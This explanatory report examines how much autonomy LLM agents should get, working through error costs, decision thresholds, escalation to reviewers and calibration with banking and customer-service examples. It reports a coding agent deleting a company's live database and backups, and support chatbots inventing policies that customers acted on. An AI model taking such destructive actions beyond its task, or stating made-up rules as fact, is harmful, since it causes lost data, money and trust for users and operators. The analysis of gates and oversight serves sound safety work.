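# Error costs and recoverability: how much autonomy to give LLM agents that take consequential actions

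## What can go wrong when a language model acts?

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that produces text. Its most familiar use is the chatbot, which answers questions people type. An LLM agent is a language model equipped with tools that let it change things, such as sending messages, moving money or editing records. Businesses use agents to write software, answer customers and process paperwork. An agent will sometimes do something it should not have done or fail to do something it should have, and these two kinds of mistake rarely do equal harm. Mistakes also differ in how easily staff can reverse them, from those that take a second to undo to those that are permanent.

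Whoever deploys an agent has to choose its autonomy level, meaning how far it may go with an action before a person gets involved. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that this is a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. A developer can make a very capable agent ask its user before every step, or let a weak one run unattended on a narrow, simple task. The level can also differ between two actions of the same agent, depending on how serious a mistake would be.

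### One agent and its tools

Suppose a bank's app has a support agent that can answer questions, recommend a product, refund a fee, send a payment and delete a customer record. A customer writes that the bank charged her an overdraft fee although her account was never overdrawn. The model cannot access her account directly, so it writes a short, structured request for her recent transactions. The bank's software runs the request and returns the list, which the model reads as text. If the fee looks mistaken, the model writes a second request, to refund it. The customer sees only the agent's final message, not these requests. Each request an agent makes to software to read or change something is called a tool call.

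Researchers have built simulated banks that work this way. *AgentChangeBench* (2025) gives its banking agent functions for finding a customer, reading transactions, locking a card, filing a dispute and handing the conversation to a human. To send money, the agent must make separate calls to create a payment request, authorise it and make the payment. Another function cancels the request. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026) adds a written policy that requires the agent to look up the customer by email address first, even when the customer has already supplied an ID, and allows it to send money only between the customer's own accounts or to verified beneficiaries.

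*CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) logs a conversation in which a simulated user asks to transfer $1,000. The agent reads the balance, which is $180, and replies that the transfer cannot go through. The user meant $50, so the agent has the software validate that amount and then makes the transfer. The exchange takes 81 seconds and four tool calls, and only the last call moves money.

Many tools can only read. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes 42 test environments with 541 tools, of which only 176 could alter anything. The others looked up information or checked whether a step was valid. Large banks make a similar distinction for software they do not control. *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that JPMorganChase, Citigroup, Bank of America and Charles Schwab all said within one week that outside agents cannot move customers' money, though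 authorised connectors may read balances.

Some banks' own assistants can take actions. In March 2026, the British bank Starling launched one that sets up savings goals and organises bill payments, according to The Next Web's *Starling launches an AI banking assistant that actually does things* (2026). Bloomberg's *Lloyds Tasks 7,000 Staffers With Testing Out AI Assistant* (2025) reports that Lloyds has announced one that will plan and execute a payment after a chat about it. The example adds a tool for deleting customer records, which the simulated bank in *AgentChangeBench* does not have.

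### Wrong actions and missed actions

A wrong action, or false positive, occurs when the system acts but should not have, and a missed action, or false negative, occurs when it should have acted but did not. The refund has four possible outcomes:

| | The agent should refund | The agent should not refund |
|---|---|---|
| It refunds | Correct: the customer gets back a fee the bank charged by mistake | Wrong action: the bank gives back a fee that was due |
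| It holds back | Missed action: the mistaken fee stays on the account | Correct: the fee stands |

The agent may also escalate, which means passing the decision to a person. Escalation avoids both errors for the moment, but it takes staff time and delays the decision.

Current models make both errors often. *Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) tested four of them on 50 tasks at two simulated banks, for a total of 1,600 attempts. In one task, the agent had to credit a customer for two returns and collect the processing fees. In 27 of 32 attempts, it subtracted the fees from the credits and then charged them again, and in 23 of those the customer ended up $344.20 short. Agents also missed required actions. On tasks that gave the agent one instruction and no further conversation, it reached an accepted main decision 574 times but left required work undone in 173 of those. Another task required the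 agent to hold some funds and then arrange for someone to verify the beneficiary. One model arranged the verification in all eight of its attempts, while the other three each did so only once or twice.

Some mistakes fit both labels. A payment to the wrong account, for example, sends money to the wrong place and leaves the intended recipient unpaid. It is simplest to count this as a wrong action, because money has moved and someone must get it back. The survey *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) describes wrong details, such as the wrong recipient or account, as the most common way agents spoil an otherwise reasonable plan.

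The labels "false positive" and "false negative" also depend on what counts as acting. A bank's fraud filter acts by blocking suspicious payments, so its false positive is an honest payment that it blocked, and its false negative is a fraudulent one that it let through. A payment agent acts by sending payments, so sending that same fraudulent payment is a false positive. The false positive rates of a fraud filter and a payment agent therefore measure opposite errors.

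This matters most for gates, which are checks, by a person or a program, that can stop an agent's action before it runs. A gate can err by stopping a harmless action (a wrong block) or by letting a harmful one through (a missed danger). Suppose the support agent tries to send $900 to a swindler and the gate approves. The agent's wrong action and the gate's missed danger result in a single $900 loss, which a bank will count twice if it adds the two error counts together. Likewise, a wrong block turns the agent's correct action into a missed action for the customer.

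### What one mistake costs

The cost of a mistake, or error cost, is everything lost through it, whoever bears the loss, including the cost of putting it right. Five quantities are worth keeping apart when estimating it:

- the probability of the error, separately for wrong actions and missed actions
- the cost of each error when it happens
- the detection time, which is how long the mistake stands before someone notices it
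- the repair time, which is how long it then takes to put right
- what remains lost after the repair.

The cost of an error can depend on how long it goes undetected. For example, a mistaken fee that stays on an account for six months may push the customer into further overdrafts. But detection time and cost can also vary separately, and a bank cannot use an estimate that combines them to decide whether to buy a better model, a better alarm or a better backup.

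The loss can fall on the customer, the firm or a third party, such as the landlord whose rent did not arrive, and whoever bears it may not be in a position to notice the mistake. In another *Bank-World* task, the agent had to divide $40,000 in cash among three business partners. In 15 of 32 attempts, it gave one partner $165 too much and left the others short by $96.25 and $68.75. The payments still came to exactly $40,000, so a check of the total would not have caught the mistake, which would have stood until one of the partners redid the sum. A bank that counts only its own losses would also put the cost of this mistake at zero. Who pays for an agent's mistakes is still being negotiated. PYMNTS reported that Bank of America is writing liability rules with agent developers.

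Accuracy, the usual score for an AI system, is the share of its decisions that were right. It counts all errors alike, so it reflects very little of the harm they do. Suppose two systems each decide on 10,000 requested payments, of which 9,000 should go out and 1,000 should not. System A sends all the good payments and 100 of the bad ones. System B stops all the bad payments and 100 of the good ones. Both are 99% accurate. Suppose also that a bad payment loses $400 and holding up a good one costs $5 in staff time and annoyance. System A's mistakes then cost $40,000 and system B's cost $500. System A also sent a tenth of the payments it should have stopped, which can't be inferred from its accuracy alone.

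For some jobs, a system that leans towards acting does less harm than System B. When a customer reports a card stolen, for example, an unnecessary freeze is a nuisance, but a missed one leaves the thief with a working card.

Real models also differ in this way. Liu and colleagues wrote two versions of each of their 263 tasks, one in which the agent should act and one, with a single detail changed, in which it should decline or ask. A model scores only if it handles both versions correctly. The top two of the 17 models they tested in spring 2026 were Gemini 3.1 Pro at 59.5% and Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.4%, a statistical tie. Gemini handled 90.5% of the "act" versions and 65.4% of the "hold back" versions correctly, while Claude handled 76.5% and 79.0%. The failures don't correspond exactly to missed and wrong actions, because half the tasks asked only for a report and an agent could fail the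 "hold back" version by stopping without saying why. Still, a bank that chose by the overall score alone would not have known that Gemini was much readier to go ahead than Claude.

One remedy is to report severity as well. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, object that accuracy treats a formatting slip and a deleted file as the same failure. They measure risk as the probability that an agent breaks a rule multiplied by the average severity of the violations. They keep risk out of their overall reliability score because averaging would hide the danger of an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1%. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) uses the same formula and notes that most agent failures are benign while some are catastrophic. The formula has no separate term for time or repair,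 although the same work says that systems that act on the world also need an assessment of recoverability.

### A bad recommendation and a deleted record

Two mistakes by the support agent show why time and repair should be considered in their own right. In one, the agent recommends a savings account that locks money away for two years to a customer who needs the money for a house deposit in six months. In the other, it deletes the whole record of a customer who asked to close one of her two accounts.

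| | Bad recommendation | Deleted record |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of error | Fairly high: the right answer depends on plans the customer may not have mentioned | Low, if the request is rare and its conditions are easy to check |
| Cost of the error | Nothing if she ignores the advice; a penalty or a lost house if she follows it | Staff time and a customer locked out; far more if the record is gone for good |
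| Detection time | Months, and perhaps never | Until her next login, or much longer for a dormant account |
| Repair time | Minutes before she signs, weeks of complaint afterwards | Minutes to hours with a good backup |
| What remains lost | Interest, penalties, a missed purchase | Changes since the last backup, or everything if there is none |

The entries are judgements about an imaginary bank, and some would differ for another bank. The table only partly supports the common view that the deletion is the dangerous action and the recommendation the safe one. The recommendation changes nothing until the customer accepts it, but she is a weak check because she asked for advice on something she did not know. If the advice was merely second-best, she may never find out, and the agent may meanwhile repeat it to thousands of others. The deletion is more drastic, but it is hard to overlook, and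 with a backup, the repair may take only a few hours.

Whether an agent's mistake can be undone often depends on the backups. In April 2026 a coding agent, the program Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for rental businesses. By the founder's account, quoted in PC Gamer's *Here we go again AI deletes entire company database and all backups*, the agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when it ran into a problem with its credentials. A single call to the cloud provider, Railway, removed the database and its backups in nine seconds, too fast for anyone to step in. The disruption lasted more than 30 hours and halted some clients' business, though the data was eventually recovered, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds*. PC Gamer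 also reports a happy ending and credits Railway with it, but the AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) instead reports significant data loss. Even if the data was recovered, the affected rental firms still lost a day of business.

The claim to be tested is that fast detection and easy reversal justify more autonomy. Oddly, this might let the imaginary bank's agent delete records unattended, provided that the bank keeps a separate copy and an alarm goes off, while the agent's harmless-looking recommendations would need closer review. The claim is attractive because a bank can often improve its alarms and backups faster than it can improve a model. But it leaves out the first two quantities. A mistake that takes a minute to undo is still expensive if it happens ten thousand times, and unequal costs affect how sure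 a system should be before it acts.

If the claim holds, it would apply to a large share of what agents now do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls made through the company's public interface, nearly half of them in software engineering. Anthropic's model Claude classified 73% of the calls as having a human involved in some way, a figure Anthropic regards as an upper bound, and only 0.8% as irreversible. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is an email to a customer. By that standard, the support agent's bad recommendation would count as irreversible once sent, but the deletion of a record with a good backup would not.

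## How sure should a system be before it acts?

An agent is seldom certain that an action is right. The support agent may estimate that an overdraft fee was probably a mistake, but it still has to refund the fee or leave it in place. How sure it should be before refunding the fee depends on how much harm would come from refunding a valid fee and how much from leaving a mistaken one in place.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an undeserved refund costs the bank $30, while leaving a mistaken fee in place costs it $60 in complaints and lost business. The agent estimates a 40% chance that the bank owes a refund. If the agent refunds the fee, there is a 60% chance that the bank loses $30, so the expected cost (the average over many such cases) is $18. If the agent doesn't refund it, there is a 40% chance that the bank loses $60, for an expected cost of $24, so refunding is cheaper even though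 the fee was probably correct.

The same comparison works for any pair of costs. Let p be the probability that acting is right, c_FP the cost of a wrong action (a false positive) and c_FN the cost of a missed action (a false negative). Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_FP, and holding back has an expected cost of p × c_FN. Acting is at least as cheap when

(1 − p) × c_FP ≤ p × c_FN.

Adding p × c_FP to both sides gives c_FP ≤ p × (c_FP + c_FN), so the system should act when

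p ≥ c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

The right-hand side is the decision threshold. For the refund it is 30/90, or one third. In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) derived this threshold for systems that sort cases into two classes. Elkan also pointed out that ordinary learning methods, which aim for accuracy, in effect use a threshold of 0.5, which is right only when both errors cost the same.

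The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two error costs. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) lists typical thresholds of 0.909 when a wrong action costs ten times as much as a missed one, and 0.091 when it costs a tenth as much. A bank that cannot put a dollar figure on either error may still be able to set a threshold by judging that one is about ten times as bad as the other.

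Correct decisions can have costs and benefits too. In that case, c_FP is how much worse acting is than holding back when the system should hold back, and c_FN is how much worse holding back is than acting when it should act. Elkan gives the example of a card payment of x dollars. Refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 to the bank because it may prevent further fraud, and refusing a legitimate one costs $20 because it annoys the customer. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the whole x, and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of x. So a wrong refusal costs 20 + 0.02x, a wrong approval costs 20 + x, and the bank should refuse when the probability of fraud is at least (20 + 0.02x) / (40 + 1.02x). This cut-off is 0.40 for a $10 payment, 0.15 for $100 and 0.04 for $1,000, so using the same one for every payment would be wrong for most of them.

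### Adding a person who can check

The system may also be able to escalate, at a price c_h that covers the reviewer's time and the delay. Assume for now that the reviewer is always right. Escalating then costs c_h whatever the truth is, and two more comparisons settle the matter. Acting is at least as cheap as escalating when (1 − p) × c_FP ≤ c_h, and holding back is at least as cheap when p × c_FN ≤ c_h. The system should therefore

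- act when p ≥ 1 − c_h/c_FP
- hold back when p ≤ c_h/c_FN
- escalate in between.

There is a range of p where review is worthwhile only if c_h/c_FN is smaller than 1 − c_h/c_FP, which rearranges to c_h < c_FP × c_FN / (c_FP + c_FN). The right-hand side is the expected cost of deciding alone when p is at the two-way threshold, where that cost is highest. A review that costs more than this is never worth requesting.

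Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) works out the case in which all errors cost the same. It deals with pattern-recognition machines such as page readers, which can set aside a doubtful character for rescanning or inspection by hand. The cut-offs are then symmetrical. If a review costs a fifth as much as an error, the machine decides alone when p is above 0.8 or below 0.2 and sends the rest for review. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) notes that such a system does not need an exact value of p, because 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision.

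Chow also showed that as a system orders more reviews, each additional one prevents fewer errors. A case is worth reviewing only if its chance of error is at least the cost of a review divided by the cost of an error. If that ratio is one to twenty, cases right at the threshold take twenty extra reviews, on average, to prevent one error.

The version with unequal costs comes from Yao's theory of three-way decisions, which *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) applies to robots that can execute, question or refuse an instruction. *CATWAY* also assigns a higher cost to asking about an unsafe instruction (2) than about a clear one (1), because a person who insists may talk the robot into executing it. Executing an unsafe instruction costs 20, and refusing a clear one costs 4. When the only doubt is whether an instruction is clear or unsafe, the robot should execute it if the probability that it is clear exceeds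 18/19 (about 0.95), refuse if that probability is below 0.4, and otherwise ask.

### A card payment that may be fraud

One example is a filter that can block a card payment, let it through or send it to an analyst. Acting here means blocking, and p is the probability of fraud. The example uses invented costs of $15 for blocking an honest payment, $400 for missing a fraud and $6 for a review.

| Probability of fraud | Expected cost of blocking | Expected cost of letting it through | Cost of a review | Cheapest choice |
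|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | $14.93 | $2.00 | $6.00 | Let it through |
| 0.03 | $14.55 | $12.00 | $6.00 | Review |
| 0.10 | $13.50 | $40.00 | $6.00 | Review |
| 0.30 | $10.50 | $120.00 | $6.00 | Review |
| 0.70 | $4.50 | $280.00 | $6.00 | Block |

Without an analyst, the filter should block a payment once the probability of fraud reaches 15/415, or 0.036, so it should block some payments that are 96% likely to be honest. With an analyst who costs $6 per review, it should let payments through up to a probability of 6/400, or 0.015, block them from 1 − 6/15, or 0.6, and send those in between for review. Review is worthwhile for some payments as long as it costs less than $14.46.

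If the action is instead closing the customer's account, the evidence and the cost of a missed fraud stay the same, but a wrong closure costs $2,000.

| | Block the payment | Close the account |
|---|---|---|
| Two-way threshold | 0.036 | 0.83 |
| With review: hold back at or below | 0.015 | 0.015 |
| With review: act at or above | 0.6 | 0.997 |
| Most that a review can be worth | $14.46 | $333.33 |

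If nobody is available to review the case, a fraud probability of 0.3 is easily high enough to justify blocking the payment but far too low to justify closing the account. When a reviewer is available, greater harm from a wrong action raises only the upper cut-off. The lower one depends on the cost of a missed fraud, which has not changed, so more cases go to people and the rest are handled as before. Derner found the same pattern in the robots' decision rule, where raising the penalty for an unsafe execution replaced executions with questions and left the refusals unchanged.

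The cost of escalating should include the expected loss from the analyst's mistakes. Suppose the analyst is wrong one time in twenty, whether the payment is fraudulent or honest. A review then costs 6 + 0.05 × 400 × p + 0.05 × 15 × (1 − p) dollars, where p is the probability of fraud. The filter should send a payment for review only if p is between 0.018 and 0.24, instead of between 0.015 and 0.6. Above 0.24, the $6 fee plus the expected cost of the analyst's mistakes exceeds the expected cost of blocking the payment. If the analyst is wrong more than about 29% of the time, a review isn't worth $6 for any payment.

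For closures, the same analyst instead raises the lower cut-off, from 0.015 to 0.22, and barely moves the upper one, from 0.997 to 0.986. Sending a customer who is almost certainly honest to this analyst adds a one-in-twenty chance of a $2,000 mistake. Escalation is therefore not automatically the safe choice, and a bank needs to know its reviewers' error rates as well as its model's.

### When the confidence is wrong

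These rules assume that p is accurate, which requires the system to be calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right at that confidence. Among payments that a calibrated filter rates at 0.1, one in ten is fraudulent.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) show in *Act or Escalate?* that if a system consistently overstates its chance of being right by μ, a confidence threshold of τ works like a threshold of τ − μ. An overconfident system therefore acts too soon, and an underconfident one escalates too often. They also estimated eight language models' confidence in their own accuracy and found overconfidence in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case.

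The cost of the bias depends on the action. Suppose the system overstates the probability of fraud by 0.05. For blocking payments, the upper cut-off of 0.6 in effect becomes 0.55, and the worst affected case costs 75 cents more than a review would have. For closing accounts, the cut-off of 0.997 becomes 0.947, where the expected loss from a wrong closure is about $106, compared with $6 for a review. The extra cost is the bias multiplied by the cost of the error, so the same bias does the most damage for the actions that need the most confidence.

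Correcting a bias takes labelled cases, meaning past cases whose right answer is known. In *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making*, Fanconi and van der Schaar (2025) used 100 of them to readjust their models' confidence scores. A hundred cases can correct a crude bias around 0.6, but they are almost useless for checking a cut-off of 0.997, where even a perfectly calibrated system would make about one mistake in 333 decisions. Until a bank has thousands of resolved closure cases, it has no practical way to find out which closures its agent could safely make alone, so a person should decide them all.

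A single correction can also fail because a model may underestimate its accuracy on some decisions and overestimate it on others. In DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's tests, GPT-5-mini estimated its own accuracy at 80% on average, close to the true figure of 78%. But it underestimated its accuracy by as much as 38 percentage points on some loan decisions and overestimated it by as much as 27 on some decisions about toxic comments. These biases cause errors on both kinds of decision even though they largely cancel out in the average. One alternative is to leave the scores uncorrected and choose the cut-offs by testing them on past cases. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule is not the best option when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate cut-off for each class.

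Scores can also be too coarse to use. A common way to estimate a model's confidence is to ask it the same question ten times and count the votes, but the votes are often unanimous. Nearly every case then gets the same score, so a cut-off admits either all of them or none. With two of the six model set-ups that Derner tested, a gate that relied on votes alone never executed a clear instruction. Derner then combined the votes with the model's graded ratings of ambiguity, infeasibility and risk, using a formula fitted to 432 labelled household instructions. This gate executed none of the 142 unsafe instructions in the tests, which covered only written decisions, not a physical robot. Derner chose which designs to consider after seeing test results, so the gate may do somewhat worse on new data.

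If the probability estimate excludes costs, the operator only has to update one number when a cost changes. The cut-offs change with it, without any retraining. Elkan recommended keeping the two separate in this way.

### When the probability is itself uncertain

A fraud probability of 0.5 may rest on plenty of conflicting evidence or on almost no evidence. Fanconi and van der Schaar treat the two cases differently. Their system sends a question to a larger model when the small model's confidence in its answer is low, and to a person when the confidence estimate itself is too uncertain.

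Suppose a bank is deciding whether to close an account, and five fraud models put the probability of fraud at 0.95, 0.93, 0.90, 0.88 and 0.70 (invented figures). The average is 0.87, which is above the two-way threshold of 0.83, but the lowest figure is well below it. If the bank cares only about its average cost and trusts the average probability, it should close the account, because expected cost is linear in the probability and the spread between models makes no difference. The case for using the lowest figure is that the bank may have no good reason to weight the five models equally. It will also use the same models on thousands of accounts, so any error in the average will be repeated many times.

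Under the cautious rule, a system acts only if the lowest plausible value of p is above the upper cut-off, holds back only if the highest plausible value is below the lower cut-off, and escalates everything else. The second condition matters when a missed fraud is the more expensive error, because letting a payment through is then the riskier choice.

*Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin, 2026) tested a rule of this type. The researchers trained several variants of a language model on the same data and let the system commit to an answer only when that answer's lowest probability under any variant was higher than every other answer's highest probability. On multiple-choice questions, the system committed 73–91% of the time and was right in 89–98% of those cases. When the researchers corrupted the text that accompanied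 the questions, its commitment rate fell from 87–92% to 65–71%.

In its basic form, their rule doesn't account for costs, so it treats a payment and a closure the same way. Adding variants can only widen the range between lowest and highest, so the number of variants determines how cautious the system is, even if nobody chose it for that reason. Agreement among variants trained on the same data is also weak evidence, because they can share a mistake.

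### When nobody can price the costs

Some errors, such as leaking a patient's records, have no agreed cost. Yamin and colleagues removed one of the two costs from some of their test problems. The correct response was to state the probability, name the missing cost and make no decision, because the threshold can't be calculated without both costs. A gate in live use, however, must either allow the request or block it.

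*Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (Messoudi and Mansar, 2026) uses a risk budget when there is no estimate of how harmful an error would be. The operator sets the maximum share of dangerous cases among those the gate lets through, say 5%. The gate then lets through as many cases as it can within that limit and blocks the rest. The method is meant for systems with no person to escalate to.

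If the scores were perfectly calibrated, the gate could let through every case with a danger score below 0.05, and the share of missed dangers would stay under 5%. When Messoudi and Mansar tried this with several models on six datasets, about half of the combinations of model, dataset and budget exceeded the limit. Choosing the cut-off with a statistical test called Learn Then Test reduced the share of combinations over the limit to 7.8%.

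The test needs a labelled sample that was not used to build the system. For each candidate cut-off, it counts how many cases the gate would have let through and how many of those were harmful. It then calculates the chance of seeing that few harmful cases if the true rate were at the limit, and rejects the cut-off if that chance is above 10%. For example, if the limit is 5% and the gate would have let through 100 cases, one of them harmful, the chance of one or none is 3.7% and the cut-off passes. If two were harmful, the chance of two or fewer is 11.8% and the cut-off fails, although the observed rate is only 2%. The procedure tests the cut-offs in an order fixed beforehand, stops at the first failure and uses the loosest one that passed. If none passes, the gate blocks every case.

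A stricter limit on missed dangers takes a larger sample to certify. By the same arithmetic, certifying a limit of one harmful case per 1,000 let through takes at least 2,302 let-through cases, none of them harmful. The limit is a rate, so a gate that meets it may still let through 1,000 harmful requests if it passes a million.

Setting a budget still implies a judgement about how bad a missed danger is compared with a wrong block. If the scores are calibrated and the budget leads to a cut-off of 0.02, the implied judgement is that a missed danger is 49 times as bad, because 1/(1 + 49) is 0.02. The operator should work out this ratio and consider whether they would defend it.

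### Deciding again at every step

An agent usually works through a task in many steps and could hand over at any of them. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, analyses a small model that can pass its task to a stronger one partway through. Let b be the current probability that the small model will get the task right, q the probability that the stronger one will, L the cost of a wrong result, h the cost of handing over and k the cost of each further step. Handing over costs h + (1 − q) × L. Finishing alone with n steps left costs n × k + (1 − b) × L. On this comparison, the small model should hand over when

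b < q − h/L + n × k/L.

Shaikh ran a simulation with 40 steps, L = 1, h = 0.15, q = 0.9 and k = 0.002. With these values, the cut-off falls from 0.828 at the first step to 0.75 at the last. The small model started with a 60% chance of success, so it handed over 62% of tasks almost immediately.

The formula is flawed because it compares handing over now only with never handing over. The small model can also take one more step for 0.002 and decide again with more evidence. To allow for this, Shaikh starts at the last step, where no further evidence can arrive, and works backwards, each time comparing the cost of handing over with the cost of taking one more step and then making the best choice. The resulting cut-off stays between 0.02 and 0.08 for almost the whole task and jumps to 0.75 at the end. With these cut-offs, the small model handed over 40% of tasks instead of 68%, accuracy rose from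 93.4% to 96.0%, and the total running cost fell.

Shaikh built the simulation to satisfy the theory's assumptions. The simulated accuracy is also favorable, since the stronger model is right 90% of the time on both easy and hard tasks. A first test on real coding models supported two of Shaikh's three predictions, but it used a constant cut-off, so it did not test the backward calculation.

Overconfidence is especially harmful here. When Shaikh made 30% of the failing tasks look like successes, the small model requested help on 37% of tasks instead of 47%, and accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%.

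Waiting does little harm in Shaikh's model because each step only adds to a draft, and a draft harms nobody until someone uses it. But an agent with tools may send money at its third step, so a decision to continue must account for the expected loss from the next tool call, which can be far larger than the computing expense. Shaikh's analysis also covers the extreme case in which one more step carries a larger loss than handing over. The system should then hand over at once, however confident it is of finishing the task. Most of the tools that Liu and colleagues catalogued can only read, so an agent can usually gather evidence at little risk and make this comparison just before a call that changes something.

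## Which mistakes cost most in customer service?

A customer service agent mostly writes to people and only sometimes calls a tool that changes something. Whether wrongly acting or wrongly holding back does more harm depends on what the customer wants. The entries below are judgements about six common actions at an ordinary shop or bank, and some would differ for a firm with unusual products.

| The agent's action | Wrong action | Missed action | Usually costlier |
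|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a policy question | It states a rule the firm does not have | It says it does not know, although the rule is on file | Wrong action, because customers act on the answer |
| Recommend a product | The product does not suit the customer | The customer gets no advice and buys nothing | Wrong action if switching later is hard, otherwise missed action |
| Refuse a request | It turns down something the policy allows | It agrees to something the policy forbids, such as letting an impostor into an account | Missed action if money or private data is at stake, otherwise wrong action |
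| Hand over to staff | Staff get a case the agent could have settled | The customer stays stuck with the agent | Missed action |
| Refund a payment | It returns money the firm was entitled to keep | It leaves a valid claim unpaid | Missed action for small sums, wrong action for large ones |
| Cancel an account | It closes an account the customer wanted to keep | It leaves open an account the customer asked to close | Wrong action |

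Each action therefore needs its own decision threshold, and the threshold for refunds also varies with the amount. An agent should hand a customer over to staff even when it would probably resolve the problem alone, because a needless handover takes a few minutes of staff time, while a customer who gets stuck may leave.

| The agent's action | Who pays | How the error comes to light | How to undo it |
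|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a policy question | The customer at first, then the firm if the customer claims the money back | Staff refuse to honour the answer | Correct it and compensate anyone who relied on it |
| Recommend a product | The customer, in fees or lost interest; the firm, if it loses a sale | Often never | Switch the product and waive the penalty |
| Refuse a request | The customer, then the firm if the customer leaves; the account holder, if an impostor gets in | A complaint, or strange activity on the account | Grant the request late; for an impostor, lock the account and trace the money |
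| Hand over to staff | The firm, for a needless handover; the customer, for a missed one | Staff see needless handovers at once, but a stuck customer may just go | Nobody can recover the staff time; a person can call the customer back |
| Refund a payment | The firm, for an undeserved refund; the customer, for a missed one | An audit or a complaint | Reclaim the money or write it off; pay the claim late |
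| Cancel an account | The customer, who loses access or goes on paying fees | The next login or the next bill | Reopen the account if its data survives; repay the fees |

Customers have reason to complain when the agent rejects a valid claim and to keep quiet when it gives them an undeserved refund, so undeserved refunds can build up unnoticed. A firm that adjusts its agent only in response to complaints will make it steadily more generous.

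### When a sentence becomes a commitment

A wrong answer to a customer's question can cost the firm money, even though answering looks like the safest of the six actions because it changes nothing in the firm's records. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, shows how. In November 2022, on the day his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares, which are reduced fares for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot replied that a customer who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the reply linked to a page stating that the airline did not accept such requests after travel.

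Moffatt bought flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back for C$1,630.36 and applied for the reduction within a week, but the airline refused. In February 2023, one of its staff admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. The two sides could not agree on a refund.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", because the chatbot was part of the airline's own website. The airline also pointed out that the correct rule was on another page, but the tribunal answered that customers have no reason to know that one part of a website is accurate and another is not. Finally, the airline relied on its contract terms but never filed the relevant text.

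The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation, meaning the airline carelessly made an untrue statement and Moffatt reasonably relied on it and lost money. It calculated that two bereavement fares would have cost C$979.48 with taxes and charges, and awarded the difference of C$650.88. Interest of C$36.14 and C$125 in tribunal fees brought the total to C$812.02. The decision came 15 months after the chatbot's answer.

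*Moffatt* is a small-claims ruling from one province, and the airline didn't produce its contract. That is too narrow a basis for a general rule that companies are liable for what their chatbots state, which is how PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* reads the decision. The ruling also depended on whether the customer's trust in the answer was reasonable, and it won't always be. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* describes a business that refunded a deposit and cancelled an order because the customer had used an invalid discount code from the business's AI. The article considers that case more straightforward because of the customer's behaviour.

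The same article draws a legal distinction between an agent's actual authority, which is what the firm has permitted it to do, and its apparent authority, which is what the firm has led customers to believe it may do. Instructions that customers never see limit only the actual authority. So a firm that tells its chatbot never to promise discounts may still have to argue over a discount the chatbot promised.

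A false answer can also do damage even when no one makes a legal claim. In April 2025, users of Cursor, an AI coding program, found that switching between devices logged them out. One wrote to customer support and got an email from "Sam", a bot, which described "one device per subscription as a core security feature" (eWeek). No such policy existed. The user posted the reply online, other developers took it as an official announcement, and several publicly cancelled their subscriptions. According to dev.ua, a Cursor representative corrected the answer on Reddit three hours later. A cofounder then apologised and said the company was investigating a bug behind the logouts (Goldman, 2025, *A customer support AI went rogue*).

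Three hours is fast for a support desk, and retracting the sentence took one post, but customers had already left and the story reached the national business press. A handover would have taken a few minutes of an engineer's time and might have led the company to the bug sooner.

### The price of holding back

Cursor's support also lost a customer through the opposite mistake, failing to hand a case over to a person. Melanie Warrick, who co-founded a health-care start-up, told Goldman that she had reported a persistent error. Support sent the same canned reply several times, probably from an AI, without solving the problem, and she stopped using the program. Unlike the invented policy, this mistake caused no public outcry, and Cursor might never have connected it with her departure.

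A wrong refusal can also be expensive. If Air Canada had paid the C$650.88 when Moffatt first asked, it would have saved the interest, the tribunal fees, months of correspondence and the time of the employee who represented it. Staff made that refusal, but an agent that strictly applied the written policy would have made it too.

Needless handovers cost less per case, but there can be many of them. *LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) estimates the costs in content moderation, the job of deciding which posts break a platform's rules. It prices a human review at the reviewer's time multiplied by hourly pay, and a wrong decision at the projected loss of business from customers who would leave because of it. A review cost about 64% as much as a wrong decision, so it is worth paying for only when the model is more than 64% likely to be wrong.

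Their routing rule uses a small statistical model to estimate whether the language model's decision is right, and sends doubtful cases to a person. The statistical model's inputs include the probabilities of the possible answers, the language model's stated confidence, and whether the language model called the evidence or the policy inconclusive. They tested the rule on about 900 moderation decisions by GPT-4o mini, of which 150 were wrong. The new rule sent 148 cases for review, compared with 331 for the best of the older rules, which looks only at the gap between the two most probable answers.

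The published accuracy scores imply that the older rule caught 117 of the 150 errors and the new one caught 105. The new rule therefore missed 12 more errors, but it cut needless reviews from 214 to 43.

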